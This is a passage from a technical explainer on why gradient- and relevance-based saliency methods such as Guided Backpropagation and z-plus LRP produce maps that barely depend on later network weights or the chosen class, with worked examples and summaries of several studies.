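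Changing the output weights can't fix this. The map is always a sum of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) with nonnegative coefficients, so its entries can't be negative. Random output weights can turn the gradient in any direction, but the Guided Backpropagation map stays in the same quadrant as the input, or is zero if every output weight is negative.

DeconvNet gives the same maps as Guided Backpropagation here because every unit is active. If we add a fourth unit with input weights (1, −2) and an output weight of 1 for class A, its sum at the input (3, 2) is −1, so it is inactive and does not affect the logit. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation exclude this unit, but DeconvNet includes it, which changes DeconvNet's map for class A to (3, −1).

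### An early warning

Two years before the randomization tests, Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), found that maps like these hardly depend on the unit they are supposed to describe. The backward pass starts at that unit and uses information saved from the forward pass about which ReLUs were active and where the pooling maxima were. Zeiler and Fergus had picked photographs that strongly excited the unit, so the saved information was also specific to it, and nobody could tell whether the picture came from the choice of unit or from the saved information.

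Mahendran and Vedaldi separated the effect of the saved information from that of the starting point by keeping the first fixed and changing only the second. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, they started the backward pass from the most active unit, then from a random unit, then from a random positive mixture of all units. They tested DeconvNet, the plain gradient, and a combination of the two that treats ReLUs exactly as Guided Backpropagation does. The pictures barely changed, particularly when the backward pass started at the last layer.

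The saved information contains no brightness values, but a lot about the picture can be inferred from it. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained further networks to reconstruct a photograph from the original network's output and some of this information. With both the ReLU patterns and the pooling switches, the reconstruction error was 46% lower than with the ReLU patterns alone and 15% lower than with the switches alone. They compare this to the Fourier transform, which splits a picture into waves. If the strengths of the waves are random but their positions are right, the edges are still recognizable.

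The maps did pick out the main object in a photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi used them to cut objects out of the background. On AlexNet, the Guided Backpropagation maps reached a mean overlap of 55.6% with the true outlines, against 57.1% for the plain gradient and 46.3% for a fixed blob. The network had learned only 215 of the benchmark's 445 kinds of object, so the maps seem to locate whatever object is in the foreground, even if the network has no logit for it.

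### Why random filters reproduce the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why the result looks like the photograph. They begin with a network that has learned nothing. It cuts the image x into overlapping patches y₁, y₂ and so on, applies N filters w₁ to w_N to every patch, and passes each result through a ReLU. A fully connected layer then computes the logit, where Vᵢⱼ is the output weight for filter i at patch j:

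f(x) = Σⱼ Σᵢ Vᵢⱼ · ReLU( wᵢ · yⱼ )

Every weight comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. At patch j, the backward pass of Guided Backpropagation computes

Σᵢ ReLU(Vᵢⱼ) · wᵢ · [ wᵢ · yⱼ > 0 ]

The square bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. If there are many filters, this sum is close to N times the average term. Because the output weights and the filters are independent, the average term is the average clipped output weight times the average of the filters that fire.

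Replacing the negative values of a normal variable with zero raises its mean from zero to c/√(2π), or about 0.4c, where c is the variable's original standard deviation.

For the second average, consider a patch of only two pixels, which we can draw as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Let the arrow point 20° above the horizontal, and let there be eight filters of length 1, spaced evenly around the circle at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on. A filter fires if its angle with the patch is less than 90°, so the filters at −45°, 0°, 45° and 90° fire. Their sum is (2.41, 1), which points at 22.5°, almost the direction of the patch. With many random filters the match becomes exact, because for every firing filter that leans to one side of the patch there is an equally likely one that leans to the other side. The sideways parts cancel and the part along the patch remains:

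average of wᵢ · [ wᵢ · yⱼ > 0 ] = ( c/√(2π) ) · yⱼ / ‖yⱼ‖

Here ‖yⱼ‖ is the length of the patch, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The same calculation covers all three methods:

| Method | Average output weight | Average filter | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | c/√(2π) · yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖ | 0 |
| DeconvNet | c/√(2π) | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | c/√(2π) | c/√(2π) · yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖ | c²/(2π) · yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖ |

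The gradient includes only the filters that match the patch, but it subtracts half of them, so they cancel. DeconvNet subtracts none, but it also includes the filters that do not match, and all the filters together average to zero. Both methods therefore produce random noise on this network. Only Guided Backpropagation keeps a signal, because it includes only the matching filters and subtracts none of them.

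The last step puts the patches back in their places, adding to each pixel its own value divided by the length of the patch, once for every patch that contains it. If all patches have the same length, as Nie and colleagues assume, the map is proportional to x except at the border of the picture. In real photographs, dark and bright patches have different lengths, but each pixel is still multiplied by a positive factor that depends only on the picture, so the map is the photograph with its contrast somewhat evened out. The output weights and the class do not appear in the result.

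### Small filters, pooling and depth

The cancelling works only if there are enough filters for the size of a patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that the number needed is proportional to the number of values in a patch. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours takes 27 values, and at most about a thousand such filters are needed to keep the error below 0.1. Many convolutional networks have layers with roughly that many filters.

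A fully connected network has far too few units for Guided Backpropagation to redraw the image. Nie and colleagues ran the method on a photograph of a tabby cat in two random networks. The map from the convolutional network, which had 256 filters that took 147 values each, showed the cat. The map from the fully connected network, which had 4,096 hidden units that took all 150,528 values of the picture, was noise. Even with the picture shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network's map was worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters. Overlap between patches probably also helps the convolutional network. Its filters are 7 pixels wide and move in steps of 2, so each pixel lies in about 12 patches, and adding these together averages out more of the noise.

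Max-pooling explains why DeconvNet worked for Zeiler and Fergus but not for Springenberg and colleagues. Pooling passes on the largest value in each window, which usually comes from an active unit because ReLU outputs are never negative. The switches therefore send the backward signal mostly to active units, as the condition DeconvNet lacks would have done. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to the random convolutional network, the DeconvNet map changed from noise to a recognizable cat. Pooling only approximates the missing condition because a window can contain several active units or none, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd textures in DeconvNet pictures.

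Nie and colleagues argue that in deeper networks the backward signal reaching the first hidden layer is again roughly normal with mean zero, so the calculation for one hidden layer still applies. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, point out a gap in this argument. After one layer of Guided Backpropagation, the backward signal already resembles that layer's activations, so the weights and the signal are no longer independent, and the average of their product no longer equals the product of their averages.

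However, the gap supports the conclusion. Zheng and colleagues prove, for filters of equal length at right angles to each other, that a backward signal matching the activations gives a map at least as close to the input as a random signal does. The resemblance to the image therefore builds up from layer to layer. They confirmed this on VGG-16 by applying the Guided Backpropagation rule to more and more layers from the top down, with the plain gradient rule in the layers below, and found that the map came closer to the input as more layers used the Guided Backpropagation rule.

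They also show that the weights need not be normally distributed, as long as no direction is more likely than another. This makes the similarity between the maps in the randomization tests less surprising, because replacing trained weights with random ones gives the later layers the kind of weights with which Guided Backpropagation copies the image best.

### What training changes

In a trained network, the filters no longer point in all directions equally. Those in the first layer respond mostly to edges, so a patch of plain sky activates few of them and barely shows up in the map. Later convolutional layers block more patches. The backward pass redraws the patches that get through, which Nie and colleagues call partial image recovery.

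They also have an argument for why the class still makes no difference. In VGG-16, the convolutional layers feed a fully connected layer of several thousand units. Suppose the backward pass from any of these units gives nearly the same map F(x). The map for a class is then a sum of these near-copies, with weights that Guided Backpropagation has made non-negative, so after rescaling it is nearly F(x) for every class. With signed weights, much of the shared part could cancel, and the differences between the units would matter more.

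The supposition is the weak point. Nie and colleagues support it by showing that the weights leading into two randomly chosen units have nearly identical histograms. But weights with the same histogram can be arranged completely differently, and the two units would then respond to different things. The case for trained networks therefore depends mainly on experiments.

### The experiments on VGG-16

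Nie and colleagues ran a class-swap test, which compares a method's maps for two class logits of the same network and picture. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they picked two logits at random and measured the distance between the two maps pixel by pixel. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for DeconvNet or Guided Backpropagation. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for DeconvNet than for Guided Backpropagation, which also gives the cleaner pictures.

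The small distances are stronger evidence than the large ones. The gradient also gave large distances on a VGG-16 with random weights, where no logit represents a class. A large distance therefore shows that a map depends on the chosen logit, but not that it explains a class correctly. A small distance between the maps for two unrelated classes shows that most of the map doesn't depend on which of the two is chosen.

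This result partly conflicts with Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding that even the plain gradient hardly depended on the starting unit. The two groups used different networks, but the conflict probably comes mainly from how they compared the maps. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged by eye which object stood out, while Nie and colleagues measured differences between pixels. Two gradient maps can cover the same dog but differ at nearly every pixel on it.

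In another experiment, Nie and colleagues made VGG-16 classify a photograph of a panda as a busby, a tall fur hat, by changing the pixels too slightly to matter to a human viewer. The gradient map changed significantly. The DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same, as we would expect of copies of the photograph, which had hardly changed either. An explanation of the prediction should have changed with it. But this is only one photograph, and the change in the gradient map doesn't prove that the map shows the reason for the new label. The altered pixels also changed which ReLUs were active, and that alone can alter a gradient.

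The most informative experiment used partly trained networks. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left all later layers random. As they moved this boundary up through the convolutional layers, the Guided Backpropagation map lost more of the background. Once the boundary reached the start of the fifth and last group of convolutional layers, the map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network. Whether the three fully connected layers, which turn visual features into class scores, were trained or random had almost no effect on the map.

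They then randomized only one layer and left the rest trained. Randomizing the first layer gave a blurry map. Randomizing a layer in the third group gave a sharp map that showed much of the background, and randomizing one in the fifth group gave a sharp map without background. The weights mattered more in earlier layers, which agrees with the erratum to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

Maps that barely change when weights are randomized can still be sensitive to other changes. When Zheng and colleagues deleted weights in the later layers instead, keeping for example only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, the maps lost much of their content. The same sensitivity appears in the three-unit network, where output weights of (1, 0, 0) give the Guided Backpropagation map (1, 0), and (0, 1, 0) gives (0, 1), at a right angle to the first. The later weights can affect the map if only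 a few of them are positive. If thousands are, their individual effects average out, and it makes little difference whether they are trained or random.

### Edges in a plain gradient

Copying explains why the object is recognizable. A separate argument explains why the map so often consists of outlines, and it applies even to the plain gradient. Adebayo and colleagues derive it for the simplest possible convolutional network, with a single 3 by 3 filter w, a ReLU and sum-pooling, which simply adds up all the results:

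f(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU( (w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ )

Here (w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ is the filter's result at position (i, j). Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the ReLU at that position is active and 0 if it is not. A pixel affects only the nine positions around it, so its gradient is

∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ

where k and l each run over −1, 0 and 1. The brightness of the pixel doesn't appear in this formula. Once the filter is fixed, the gradient depends only on which of the nine ReLUs are active. In an evenly lit region they are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge some of them can switch, and the value changes.

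This happens, for example, with filter weights (−2, 3, −2) on a strip of pixels that is dark on the left and bright on the right. Both areas continue beyond the table.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter result | −1 | −1 | −1 | −9 | 3 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| ReLU active | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
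| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient is zero in both the dark and the bright area and marks the boundary between them, even though nobody trained this filter to find edges. Reversing all the filter's signs changes the gradient to 1, 1, 1, −1, 4, −1, 1, 1, which marks the same place. The values in the map depend on the weights, but the picture determines where they change. A filter such as (1, 1, 1) is an exception because it is active everywhere on this strip and gives every pixel a gradient of 3, but a random filter usually has weights of both signs.

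Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may apply to deeper networks. This seems doubtful for the plain gradient, because Nie and colleagues found that it gives noise on random networks with many filters. The two results are compatible because the sum-pooling network gives every unit an output weight of 1. The backward signal at each ReLU is therefore positive, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to remove and produces the same map as the plain gradient. Output weights with random signs would scramble the outlines in the gradient, but Guided Backpropagation would keep them visible by removing the negative signals.

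### How far the comparison with an edge detector holds

In a further experiment supporting their comparison to an edge detector, Adebayo and colleagues blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and computed the maps again. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much like those of the full photograph, so these maps contain little besides edges.

Unlike an edge detector, Guided Backpropagation uses the trained weights of the early layers. Nie and colleagues compared its maps with the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts from each pixel the value of the pixel to its left. The two looked similar at first glance, but the edge detector marked every change in brightness along a row, while Guided Backpropagation left out some of the background.

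Zheng and colleagues traced where in the network the background disappears. For a photograph of a bird among leaves and branches, Guided Backpropagation on a random VGG-16 reproduced the scene, while on the trained network it kept the edges of the bird and lost the leaves and branches. They then started the backward pass in the middle of the trained network, using the activations there as the signal. The branches came back, so the layers above that point must have removed them. The colours did not come back, so the network had lost them in lower layers.

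Zheng and colleagues conclude from this that such maps show the information a network uses to decide. That claim is too strong when the decision is between two classes. In the three-unit network, the map for class A gives a positive score to an input that lowers the logit for class A. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that the map shows the parts of the picture that activate the trained convolutional layers. An edge detector would outline the branch as clearly as the bird, whereas Guided Backpropagation on a trained network mostly outlines the bird. But judging by the class-swap results, it would draw nearly the same bird for the logit of an unrelated class.

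## Why some relevance-propagation rules lose the later layers

Some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also give nearly the same map for every class, but for a different reason from Guided Backpropagation. They divide a score into non-negative shares at every layer, and each layer mixes the shares further. After enough layers, the result hardly depends on which logit the score came from.

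### How relevance passes from one layer to the next

LRP distributes the chosen logit back through the network. Each unit receives an amount called its relevance and divides it among the units of the layer below. Most rules are designed to conserve relevance, meaning that the relevance in every layer adds up to the logit, apart from what the biases absorb.

The basic rule, LRP-z, divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to that unit's sum. Let aᵢ be the output of unit i in the lower layer, wᵢⱼ its weight into unit j of the upper layer, and Rⱼ the relevance of unit j:

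Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ ) · Rⱼ

If an input lowered the sum, its contribution is negative and so is its share. If the positive and negative contributions almost cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become huge. The alpha-beta rule avoids this by dividing the two kinds separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( α · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (aₖwₖⱼ)⁺ − β · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σₖ (aₖwₖⱼ)⁻ ) · Rⱼ

Here (u)⁺ is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise, and (u)⁻ is the size of u if u is negative and 0 otherwise. Conservation requires α − β = 1. The most common setting with a negative part is α = 2 and β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes the negative part and gives the z-plus rule:

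Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (aₖwₖⱼ)⁺ ) · Rⱼ

Two other well-known methods use the z-plus rule under different names. Deep Taylor Decomposition derives it from a linear approximation of each unit around a chosen reference point, and applies it to every layer that follows a ReLU. Excitation Backpropagation, as *Playing the Network Backward* points out, describes the same rule as a random walk. The walk starts at the chosen logit and moves down one layer at a time, choosing each next unit with a probability proportional to its positive contribution. A pixel's score is the probability that the walk ends there.

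The three-unit network that showed the fault of Guided Backpropagation also shows how z-plus discards negative contributions. At the input (3, 2), its hidden units contribute 3, −4 and 5 to the class A logit of 4. LRP-z passes these amounts back. The third hidden unit adds the two inputs, so its relevance of 5 splits into 3 and 2, and the map is (6, −2). The z-plus rule ignores the −4 and divides the logit of 4 between the other two units in the ratio 3 to 5, which gives the map (3, 1).

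| Rule | Class A | Class B | Cosine between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-z | (6, −2) | (−3, 4) | −0.82 |
| z-plus | (3, 1) | (0.43, 0.57) | +0.82 |

Both rules conserve relevance, since the maps add up to the logits of 4 and 1. But the z-plus maps for the two classes point in similar directions, while the LRP-z maps point in nearly opposite ones. The z-plus maps are still distinguishable here because this network has only two layers.

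### What many layers of non-negative shares do

The problem resembles a random walk, whose end point depends less on its starting point the longer the walk runs. Sixt and colleagues proved a corresponding theorem about matrices.

For a given input, the z-plus rule for one layer is a matrix with no negative entries. Each column shows how one upper unit divides its relevance among the lower units. The backward pass multiplies the starting relevance by one such matrix per layer.

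The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, of bounded size and without columns of zeros. It requires the sequence to have a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Then the product converges to a matrix of rank 1, which is a single column c multiplied by a single row γᵀ:

A₁A₂A₃… = c γᵀ

Multiplying any starting relevance v by this product gives c · (γᵀv). Since γᵀv is a single number, the starting relevance can change the size and sign of the result but not its direction. Software rescales a saliency map before drawing it, which also removes differences in size.

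Sixt and colleagues explain the proof with a shrinking cone. If we draw the columns of A₁ as arrows from one point, their non-negative mixtures fill a cone. Every column of A₁A₂ is such a mixture, so it lies inside the cone. The columns of A₁A₂A₃ are mixtures of those columns, so they lie inside an even narrower cone. The proof tracks the cosine of the widest angle between the columns. This cosine never falls as the product grows longer and can't exceed 1, so it converges. They show that its limit can be below 1 only in cases the theorem excludes.

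A matrix with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) shows how fast this can happen. Suppose every layer uses this matrix, and compare the starting relevances (1, 0) and (0, 1). The gap is the difference between their first entries.

| Layers passed | Start at (1, 0) | Start at (0, 1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
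| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |

Both rows of numbers approach (0.571, 0.429). Each layer shrinks the gap between them to 0.3 of its size because the two columns have 0.7 in common, with both sending at least 0.4 to the first unit and at least 0.3 to the second. After 16 layers the gap is about 4 billionths.

If the columns were (1, 0) and (0, 1), they would have no nonzero entry in the same position, and the gap would stay at 1. This is why the theorem excludes orthogonal columns. The first layer of the three-unit network has such a pair, because its first hidden unit sends all its relevance to the first input and its second sends all its relevance to the second input.

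In a fully connected layer, each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below, so the columns usually overlap a lot. Convolutional layers mix relevance more slowly. A filter that covers a single position sends no relevance to neighbouring positions, so the directions converge separately at each position. Larger filters overlap and spread the convergence across the image.

The layers closest to the input come last in the backward pass and have the most influence on the common direction, so the saliency map still depends on their weights and on the image.

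The theorem applies in the limit of infinitely many layers and doesn't specify how fast the matrix product converges. Sixt and colleagues therefore multiplied random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. The product of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications its columns were identical up to the computer's rounding error.

### The experiments on trained networks

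Sixt and colleagues then tested three networks on 200 validation images. Two were VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet. The third was a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on the small images of CIFAR-10.

The class-swap test compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen logit. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example, the z-plus maps on VGG-16 for the logits "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture had an L1 distance of 0.000371, after both maps were rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

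The cascading randomization test divided the methods into the same two groups on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. On VGG-16, one group kept an SSIM close to 1 even after the randomization had reached the convolutional layers. Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the z-plus map, as the theorem allows, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the original map with the inverted one and used the higher score.

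SSIM has known faults, and it is unclear what a sound saliency map should look like after the weights are randomized. Neither problem affects the third measurement, cosine similarity convergence, which leaves the network unchanged and replaces the relevance at the final layer with random numbers. It compares backward passes from two random starting vectors by measuring the cosine similarity between their results at each layer. Using five random vectors per image gave 1,000 backward paths for each method.

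Nearly all the modified rules reached a cosine of at least 0.99, including z-plus and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. The exceptions were LRP-z, DeepLIFT and, on VGG-16, a more strongly signed alpha-beta rule. Even on the six-layer network, the median for z-plus exceeded 0.999999. In convolutional layers, the measure compares directions at each position separately, so two starts can score high even if one puts more relevance on the left of the picture and the other puts more on the right. The class-swap test checks for this because it compares whole maps.

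Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the problem because there is no known correct explanation to compare a map with, so it is easy to blame the network for an odd one. They also suggest that the standard datasets hide the problem, because most of their pictures show one kind of object, and a map that ignores the class will still mark that object.

*Playing the Network Backward* treats a backward pass as a distribution over routes through the network and computes a distance between two such distributions. Under cascading randomization, this distance separates trained from randomized networks even where their pixel maps stay similar. The random walks take different routes but end in the same places. The backward pass contains information about the later layers, but a heat map omits it because it shows only the end points.

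### Why negative relevance helps

LRP-z stays sensitive to the later layers because its matrices contain negative entries. Its columns add up to 1, as those of z-plus do, but a column can be (1.5, −0.5). If the other column is (−0.5, 1.5), the gap between the starting vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) doubles to 2 after one layer instead of shrinking. In networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, LRP-z gives exactly gradient times input. For example, the (6, −2) for class A is the gradient (2, −1) times the input (3, 2). LRP-z therefore depends on the later layers through the gradient, and multiplying by the input leaves a trace of the image in the map.

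DeepLIFT provides the best evidence that the signs matter. It compares the network's activity on the picture with its activity on a reference input, such as a blurred copy, and passes the differences back. It keeps positive and negative relevance in separate accounts but lets each feed the other. In a linear layer, the new positive relevance of units whose activity rose above the reference is

positive weights × positive relevance + negative weights × negative relevance

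Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, so that each account used only weights of its own sign. The positive account then became a product of non-negative matrices, and so did the negative account, because the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative. As the theorem predicts, the altered DeepLIFT converged about as fast as z-plus, although rounding problems spoiled the measurement in the first layers of ResNet-50.

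A few negative entries don't prevent convergence. Setting α = 2 and β = 1 subtracts negative contributions, but the maps still converge. With α = 5 and β = 4, they converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50. They were also noisier, which makes this setting a poor fix for anyone who chose LRP for its clean maps.

The theorem doesn't cover PatternAttribution, which also failed. This method estimates for each unit a pattern a, the direction in the layer's input h that carries the unit's signal:

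a = cov[h]w / ( wᵀ cov[h] w )

In this formula, w is the unit's weight vector and cov[h] describes how the inputs vary together. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by cov[h] turns it towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. The formula multiplies each unit's weight vector by cov[h] once, so the patterns in a layer tend to point the same way. This is why PatternNet, a related method that propagates relevance back through the patterns alone, converges.

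PatternAttribution multiplies each entry of the pattern by the corresponding weight. Sixt and colleagues found no theorem describing how this affects a long product of the resulting matrices, so they measured how strongly one direction dominates in each layer and whether the dominant directions of neighbouring layers align. Both the dominance and the alignment were stronger than for the plain weights, at least in some layers. This makes convergence plausible, but they had only one set of patterns, for one network.

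### Composite and contrastive repairs

Before 2020, developers of LRP had noticed that its attributions depended only weakly on the class being explained, and they proposed several fixes. One is a composite rule that uses LRP-z in the fully connected layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. LRP-z is signed and preserves the differences between classes in the layers where they are largest, while the alpha-beta rule keeps noise out of the saliency map.

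Sixt and colleagues tested composites with α = 1 and α = 2. On VGG-16, randomization mostly made the maps stronger in some regions and weaker in others, while the details within each region stayed the same. This is because the relevance vectors, compared by the cosine measure, stayed apart through the fully connected layers and began to align as soon as the alpha-beta rule was applied. On VGG-16, a composite can therefore show which region favours a class, but not reliably which details within that region do.

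ResNet-50 benefits less because it has only one fully connected layer, which sits above an averaging layer that treats all positions alike. Its last convolutional layers work on only a 7 by 7 grid, so a few 3 by 3 filters are enough to mix relevance across the whole image. The composite map converged for ResNet-50 as well.

Contrastive variants subtract one map from another. Contrastive LRP computes a z-plus map for the chosen class and another for all other classes combined, scales both to the same total, subtracts the second from the first and keeps the positive part. Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation subtracts at the final layer, using a second copy of that layer with the sign of every weight reversed. Both methods are more sensitive to the chosen class than their non-contrastive versions. Sixt and colleagues object that the layers below still converge, so adding more fully connected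 layers would make the maps insensitive to the class again.

In the matrix example, subtracting one map from the other after three layers leaves (0.027, −0.027). The shared direction cancels exactly because both maps add up to 1, and the remainder correctly separates the two starts. But the remainder is less than 3% of the relevance, and each further layer shrinks it until it is smaller than the rounding errors. A contrastive map that is informative in a shallow network can therefore be worthless in a deep one. The colours wouldn't reveal this, because software would stretch the remainder over the full colour range however small it was.

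Two years later, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who work on relevance propagation, argued in reply in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the later layers are random. If the early layers don't respond to a feature, the later layers can't either, whether they are trained or random, so a correct map gives that feature a score near zero in both cases.

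Binder and colleagues demonstrated this on VGG-16, keeping the network up to layer 12 and randomizing the rest with five seeds. They used a composite rule, with LRP-z in the fully connected layers and the gamma rule in the convolutional layers. The gamma rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ, and they varied γ from 1.0 to 0.01. A lake, skin and grass had little relevance before and after randomization, while a hat, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stood out in both. They also point to occlusion tests, in which LRP does better than the gradient.

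Binder and colleagues' argument about the lake is correct, so nobody should expect a similarity of zero. But it doesn't explain the class-swap results, which come from a single trained network whose early layers respond to many features that should count differently for a cat and a dog. They also accept the randomization test as a yes-or-no check of whether new weights affect the map at all. The z-plus maps on VGG-16 nearly fail even that check, since randomizing the last layer changed little besides their sign and size.

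### SplitLRP

A rule from 2026 shows the same symptom under another name. The form of relevance propagation that barely responded to randomization in *Hidden Monotonicity* was the paper's own proposal, SplitLRP. The method first rewrites a trained network as the difference between two networks that have only non-negative weights. It does this with the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

Both sides equal 2 when a = 5 and b = 3, and 0 when a = 3 and b = 5. SplitLRP then applies the basic LRP rule, with a small stabilizer, to the pair of networks.

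| Method | Rank correlation with signs | Edge histograms | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, four settings | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

SplitLRP left the order of the pixels practically unchanged, although by SSIM alone its maps would seem to change more than DeepLIFT's, not less. SSIM is sensitive to brightness and contrast, so SplitLRP's lower score probably reflects a change in the size of the values, which is all the last layers can alter when the product is nearly rank-1.

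*Hidden Monotonicity* attributes the insensitivity to exploding gradients. Products of non-negative weights can't cancel, so they grow enormously with depth, and changes in the last layers become insignificant by comparison. This can't be the full explanation because, as the paper notes, LRP rescales the relevance at every layer and the total doesn't grow. The theorem of Sixt and colleagues explains the insensitivity better. If the weights and activations are non-negative, no contribution is negative, and LRP-z becomes the z-plus rule. In both explanations, the insensitivity arises because the split removes negative weights.

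SplitLRP nevertheless did well at finding objects. On VGG-16, its highest-scoring pixel lay inside the labelled object in 87% of test images, against 68% for the best standard LRP setting in the comparison. A map can score well on this measure without using the last three layers, because the early and middle layers are enough to locate the object.

### Rules for transformers

Transformers need additional rules because of attention. For each token (a piece of a word or a patch of an image), the network computes a weighted average of vectors called values, taken from all tokens. If A contains the weights and V the values, the output is the product AV. The weights come from comparing two other sets of vectors, the queries and keys, and applying a softmax, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1. Both A and V depend on the input, so a rule must specify how to divide the relevance of their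 product between A and V.

CP-LRP treats the attention weights A as a constant and sends all the relevance to the values V. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between A and V, then passes A's share back through the softmax to the queries and keys. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that both methods use the epsilon rule for linear layers. This rule is LRP-z with a small number added to the denominator to keep it away from zero.

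This choice matters for the later layers because the epsilon rule keeps negative contributions. The rank-1 theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, and there is no mathematical reason to expect the collapse that affects z-plus. Attention rollout, an older method that multiplies the attention matrices of all layers together, is more vulnerable because those matrices have only non-negative entries and the method never uses the logit.

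*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP, one of the newer rules, has another fault. It can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. For example, the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4) is 24. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, splitting the relevance equally between the two factors at each product gives (6, 6, 12). If it first multiplies x₂ by x₃, the result is (12, 6, 6). The paper confirms this with two small attention networks that have the same weights and differ only in the order of multiplication. Their AttnLRP maps correlated at 0.79, while a method that depends only on the function would give 1.

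New weights that change the function leave the z-plus map unchanged. AttnLRP has the opposite fault, because its map changes even though the function stays the same.

You et al. also compared both rules with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the logit falls when one word is removed. With BERT on sentences from film reviews, CP-LRP correlated with these scores at 0.52 and AttnLRP at 0.22. On longer reviews the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP. Ignoring the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. But when they removed words cumulatively in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short sentences.

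Neither rule fully accounts for word order. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) shows that the standard rules lose the relevance belonging to a token's position, and adds a separate map for position to restore it. Holding the attention weights constant is still common, though. *RelP* (2025), which uses relevance to find the parts of a language model responsible for a behaviour, lists it as the rule for attention.

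LRP performs well in some comparisons. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested it on three transformers that process gene activity data. LRP had the highest faithfulness on all three, measured by masking the genes it ranked as relevant. But the study used the same masking test to choose the combination of LRP rules for each network, which gave LRP an advantage over methods with nothing to adjust.

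Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found in *HiLRP* that a straightforward extension of AttnLRP fails on five transformers that merge image patches from stage to stage. The relevance either fell to exactly zero deep inside the network or grew to several times the logit. The maps still located objects well, because a map that adds up to zero still has a highest pixel. A central blob that was the same for every image also scored almost perfectly on datasets with large, centred objects.

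HiLRP restores conservation with one rule for each of four basic operations, and it uses z-plus where the network merges patches. A few z-plus steps among signed ones don't necessarily cause a collapse, but conservation doesn't rule one out. In the matrix example, the relevance adds up to 1 at every layer even as the difference between the two starting points disappears.

A rule can produce similar maps without having collapsed. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) used CP-LRP on a vision transformer to explain how strongly a test image matched different reference images, and the heat maps were often nearly identical. The network's vectors for the reference images pointed in almost the same direction, so the backward passes started from almost the same relevance. Starting from random vectors instead, as in the cosine measure of Sixt and colleagues, can distinguish this case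 from collapse. If the maps then differ, the rule still responds to its starting point.

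## Objections to the randomization tests and proposed repairs

Critics of the randomization tests agree that an explanation of a network has to depend on the network's weights, but they doubt that comparing saliency maps before and after randomizing the weights is a good way to test this. The maps can look alike because the trained and random networks respond to the same pixels, and noise alone can make them look different.

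### Pictures with a single object

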